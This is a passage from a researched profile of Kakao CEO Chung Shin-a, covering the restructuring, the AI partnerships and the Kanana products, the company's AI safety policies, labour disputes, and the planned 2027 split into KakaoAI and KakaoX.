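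Some of the businesses Kakao gave up were well known. In March 2026 Kakao Games announced a deal with LINE Yahoo, the Japanese company that runs the LINE messaging app. An investment vehicle funded by LINE Yahoo would buy some of Kakao's shares in the games company, 240 billion won of new shares and 60 billion won of convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares. The deal was due to close in May, giving LINE Yahoo control and leaving Kakao as the second-largest shareholder. Kakao had also moved the Daum portal into a separate company, AXZ. The Korean AI company Upstage was considering buying AXZ and was examining its books, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Jungsin A's Second Term' Kakao Accelerates AI-Centered Business Restructuring (Comprehensive)*.

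Chung told shareholders that month that the reduction was in its final stages. She said Kakao would in future work with strategic partners and avoid putting jobs or the company's stability at risk. The games deal fits that description, since Kakao kept a large stake and the business received new money.

Under Chung, Kakao's revenue rose 3% in 2025 to a record 8.0991 trillion won, and its operating profit rose 48% to a record 732 billion won. Both rose by roughly 240 billion won, so Kakao's costs hardly changed. This is consistent with Asia Business Daily's explanation that restructuring accounted for much of the higher profit. Fortune reported that Kakao made a net profit of $360 million after a net loss in 2024.

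But the share price stayed weak, and shareholders questioned her about it at the annual meeting on 26 March 2026. She said she felt "a heavy sense of responsibility" and took their frustration very seriously. She offered a 10% increase in total dividends and the cancellation of 1,420,723 treasury shares (shares Kakao held in itself). The dividend came to only 75 won a share, about 0.2% of the share price that September, and the cancelled shares were only about 0.3% of the total.

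### OpenAI, Kanana and the AI Studio

In February 2025 Kakao became the first Korean company to partner with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Chung told Forbes Asia that summer that Kakao had needed "a trustworthy partner" that also led in performance and innovation, Asia Business Daily reported. She wanted to build an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, for people who might not know what AI is.

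Kakao then introduced two services. ChatGPT for Kakao lets people use ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk without installing another app. Kanana in KakaoTalk uses Kakao's own AI and runs on the user's phone, which Kakao says protects privacy. Kakao also built tools that let outside companies connect their services to its agents. In February 2026 Chung announced another partnership, with Google, in which Kakao would use Google's AI chips and work on an interface for Google's smart glasses.

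When reporters asked her in August 2026 whether Kakao would keep developing its own models, she said it would, because most foreign models were made for business customers and Kakao needed cheaper ones that could understand the context of its users' lives (정, 2026, in *[일문일답] 카카오 "인적분할, 주주가치 제고 위한 결정⋯카카오X, 지주사 전환 계획 無*). Running a free service for some 50 million people on someone else's model could become very expensive, so cost is the stronger of her two reasons. The other is less convincing because Kakao offers ChatGPT, a consumer service, in its own app.

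Chung took direct charge of this work on 1 February 2026, when Kakao merged the teams that built its models with those that built its services. The new organisation, AI Studio, had six units and aimed to develop and release new features in one-month cycles. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unifies AI Organization...CEO Jung Shina to Oversee It Directly*, a Kakao representative said each studio leader would have authority and responsibility "comparable to that of a founder". Chung knew this way of working well from ten years of advising founders. The studio leaders' freedom was also close to what she had taken away from the heads of affiliates in 2024, except that the studio leaders worked under her supervision.

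Two senior AI executives left around the time Chung took over a faster release schedule. Lee Sangho, who had overseen the quality and safety of Kakao's AI, left in January, and Kim Byunghak, who had led the development of the Kanana models, left soon afterwards. Kakao said their terms had expired and that the reorganisation was not the reason.

She presented the next stage, Kanana Space, on 13 October 2026 at Kakao's annual developer conference. It is a general assistant that users can call up anywhere in KakaoTalk, even in the middle of a chat, and ask to send money, buy a gift or make a booking. In one of her examples, a user asks for "what I ordered last time", and the assistant checks past purchases and suggests bottled water. Chung said the same request could mean different things in different situations, so the assistant needs both a memory of the user and information about the current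 situation. 안 (2026) reported in *정신아 카카오 "말 한마디로 주문·예약까지...AI로 다음 10년 연결* that Kakao plans to keep costs down by sending difficult requests to one model and short, simple ones to another.

### AI safety

Kakao announced its AI Safety Initiative at the same conference two years earlier, in October 2024. The initiative is a set of company guidelines for AI systems, from design through testing and release to later updates. Kakao divides it into ethical principles, a repeating cycle of risk management and a structure for governing risk. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*, it covers risks from people as well as from AI. In May 2025 Kakao released Kanana Safeguard, a set of three safety models that anyone may download, change and use commercially. In July 2026 it added a panel of outside experts to advise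 its subcommittee on AI and technology ethics. The panel includes philosophers and Kim Myung-ju, director of the AI Safety Research Institute. Edaily linked the panel to the spread of AI agents and South Korea's new AI law.

These are company policies, and other people have often spoken for them. Kim Kyung-hoon, Kakao's AI safety lead, for instance, gave the statement on AI ethics that accompanied Kanana Safeguard. Chung's own remarks have been more practical. In her October 2026 speech she said that the assistant should understand what a user intends, make the necessary checks and complete an order safely. That is sensible for software that spends people's money, but she did not say which actions would need the user's approval. Her October 2025 letter listed shareholder value, training AI experts and support for small businesses as commitments under the heading of responsible management.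 Kakao pledged about 50 billion won over five years for AI training, research and start-ups with four science and technology institutes. Responsibility here means what a large company owes the country, rather than how it handles the risks of its AI. Since February 2026, though, Chung has been directly in charge of AI Studio, which makes her responsible for how safely new features reach users as well as how fast.

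### The redesign and the union

The most public dispute of her first term was over a redesign of KakaoTalk. In September 2025 Kakao changed the app's Friends tab from a plain list of contacts into something closer to a social media feed, and many users objected. Hong Min-taek, the chief product officer, drew much of the criticism, amid concerns that he had pushed the change through despite internal opposition.

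Chung responded at the March 2026 shareholders' meeting by promising a "Kanana Lab", where users could try AI features and comment on them before release. On the controversy around Hong, she said Kakao would "continue to change the top-down decision-making culture". Asia Business Daily read this as acknowledging the concerns about how he had made the decision. User testing directly addresses part of the problem, because it would probably have shown early that users disliked the new tab. The promise about culture is harder to judge, and it is in some tension with her decision a month earlier to put AI development under her own control.

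Relations with staff got worse that year. In June 2026 employees held the first strike in Kakao's 20-year history, after the company called the union's pay demands a heavy burden. On 19 August the union published what executives had earned in the first half of the year. Hong Eun-taek, Chung's predecessor, received 3.28 billion won, partly from stock options, and Hong Min-taek, the former chief product officer, received 2.82 billion won. Chung received 1.21 billion won. The union said it did not oppose high pay as such. It wanted Kakao to publish how it sets executive pay, apply the same principles to everyone and make executives bear some of the consequences of failure, according to 박 (2026), in *카카오 노조 "성과는 경영진 몫, 실패는 구성원·주주 감당 왜?*.

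The complaint was more about the two Hongs' pay than Chung's. The 2.82 billion won paid to the man many blamed for the redesign was an obvious target. Two days later, when Kakao announced it would split, Chung said employees' working conditions would carry over unchanged. This addressed worries about the split but did not answer the union's questions about pay.

### A second term and a plan to split

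Shareholders re-elected Chung to the board on 26 March 2026, and the directors confirmed her as chief executive until March 2028. Her targets for 2026 were more than 10% revenue growth and a 10% operating margin. The margin was already about 9% in 2025, so the growth target was much harder to meet. Kakao also wanted people to spend 20% more time in KakaoTalk each day, mainly by using AI services.

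By then the board was considering a far larger change, splitting the company into KakaoAI and KakaoX. It approved the split on 21 August. Kim Do-young, who is to run KakaoX, said that day that discussions with directors had begun early in the year. Chung will run KakaoAI, which will take KakaoTalk, advertising, online shopping and AI, along with most of the parent company's staff. KakaoX will keep the bank, the taxi-hailing firm, the entertainment businesses and other investments. The businesses going to KakaoAI had revenue of about 2.7 trillion won in 2025, a third of the group's total.

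Chung described the split as a move to "a structure of speed and accountability suited for the AI era", as translated in *Seizing the AI Golden Opportunity* (Lee, 2026). She said it would free KakaoAI from managing subsidiaries and let it put all its resources into its main business. Kim made a more financial argument. Brokers valued the group's businesses at 34.2 trillion won in total, but its market value averaged 16.8 trillion won over three months. He blamed much of the gap on the difficulty of valuing an AI platform, a bank and a taxi service as one company.

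KakaoAI's targets for 2030 include revenue of more than 6 trillion won, of which 1 trillion won would come from AI, and an operating margin above 30%. Revenue would have to grow by about 17% a year from its 2025 level. Kakao also wants more than 20 million people to use its AI every day.

Chung told reporters how she had reached the 20 million. About 30 million people actively chat on KakaoTalk, and 60% to 70% of the monthly users of Kanana in KakaoTalk use it on a given day. Applying that rate to the 30 million gives 18 million to 21 million. She added that people who use AI spend at least 50% more time in the app than those who don't. Both steps assume that everyone else will behave like the early users, who are probably keener on AI than average and may already have spent more time in KakaoTalk. Kakao's target for 2026 was only 5 million monthly users, and it expects to start making money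 from these services in 2027, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 주주 환원 계획은, 분할 후 주가는 어떻게⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오*.

### Investors' doubts

Kakao's shares fell 7.49% on the day of the announcement. Investors had disliked Kakao's earlier separations of businesses from the parent company. It listed Kakao Games in 2020 and KakaoBank and Kakao Pay in 2021, and the parent's shareholders received no shares in them. This time they will receive shares in both parts of the company. Under the August terms, someone with 100 Kakao shares would get 36 in KakaoAI and 64 in KakaoX.

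The ratio reflects the book value of each side's net assets, as is usual in South Korea, and the market will price each company when trading resumes. Kim So-hye, an analyst at Hanwha Investment & Securities, told Nam (2026), in *Kakao spin-off plan faces lingering investor distrust*, that the split made Kakao simpler but that its AI business had "yet to prove its monetization potential". Calling KakaoAI an AI company would not by itself make it worth more. This seems a better objection than one about the ratio, since the split removes a distraction for Chung but gives her no new product or customers.

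Act, an online platform for small shareholders, questioned in September whether the split would bring enough benefit and asked Kakao what it would do to raise the value of their shares (박, 2026, in *카카오 인적분할에 뿔난 소액주주*). The union campaigned against the plan, arguing it could harm shareholders. Kakao held meetings for small shareholders on 16 September and 20 October, but Kim Do-young and other executives answered questions. At the second meeting, someone asked whether management would take responsibility if the share price did not recover. Kim said shareholders would judge how well managers carried out their decision, and that he would discuss with the new board tying executive pay to shareholder value (정, 2026, in *[일문일답] 인적분할 주총 2개월 앞으로⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오 "자회사 매각 無*).

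On 15 October Chung told staff that the split was a new start, and in November she and Kim travelled to Hong Kong and Singapore to meet more than ten foreign investors and institutions (유, 2026, *카카오 정신아·김도영 '투톱', 홍콩·싱가포르서 해외 IR···인적분할 설득*). By then Kim had joined her as co-chair of the CA Council. Kakao said the arrangement would keep decisions consistent until the split (박, 2026, *카카오 CA협의체 공동의장에 김도영 카카오X 대표 내정*). It also gave Kim a formal say over the affiliates before he took charge of them.

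### The delay to 2027

On 5 November Kakao delayed the whole timetable by about a month because the review of KakaoAI's stock market listing needed more time. The shareholder vote, first set for 17 December 2026, is now due on 15 January 2027. The split would take effect on 1 February, and the two companies would begin trading on 25 February. Shareholders registered on 18 December will be able to vote, according to 유 (2026), in *카카오, 인적분할 일정 한 달 연기···카카오AI 출범 내년 2월로*.

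Kakao also changed the terms of the split, assigning another 263.6 billion won to KakaoAI. This will raise KakaoAI's share from 0.36 to about 0.39 and reduce KakaoX's to about 0.61. Kakao also brought forward half of a 300 billion won plan to buy back and cancel shares. The money comes from its sale of shares in Dunamu, the start-up that Kakao Ventures had backed in 2013. Kakao expected to buy 5,154,639 shares for 150 billion won, or 29,100 won each. The shares had closed at 33,500 won on 16 September, so Kakao's efforts to persuade the market had not stopped the share price from falling.

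After the appeal court's acquittals on 20 November, Chung told staff in a message that day that she could set down some of the weight she had been carrying. She hoped the verdict would be a small comfort to colleagues who had endured the investigation and trial, and she expected Kim Beom-su to support the company with a lighter heart. Most of the message was about the future. She wrote that AI was changing daily life faster than mobile phones had, and that Kakao needed the spirit of its early days, when people questioned familiar inconveniences and quickly built services with their colleagues. She said the clearest answer Kakao could give the public was a good service that people could trust, according to 정 (2026), in *'2심 무죄'에 정신아 카카오 대표 "무거운 마음 덜어*.

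The split needs the support of two-thirds of the votes cast at the January meeting and at least one-third of all shares. Small shareholders own 64.83% of Kakao, so they could decide the result if enough of them vote (정, 2026, in *[IT돋보기] 카카오 인적분할 내년 2월로⋯1500억원 규모 자사주는 조기 소각*). The finance chief, Shin Jong-hwan, has said only that Kakao would have to think again if they rejected the plan. Chung would then still head an undivided Kakao and all its affiliates, with a term running to March 2028.
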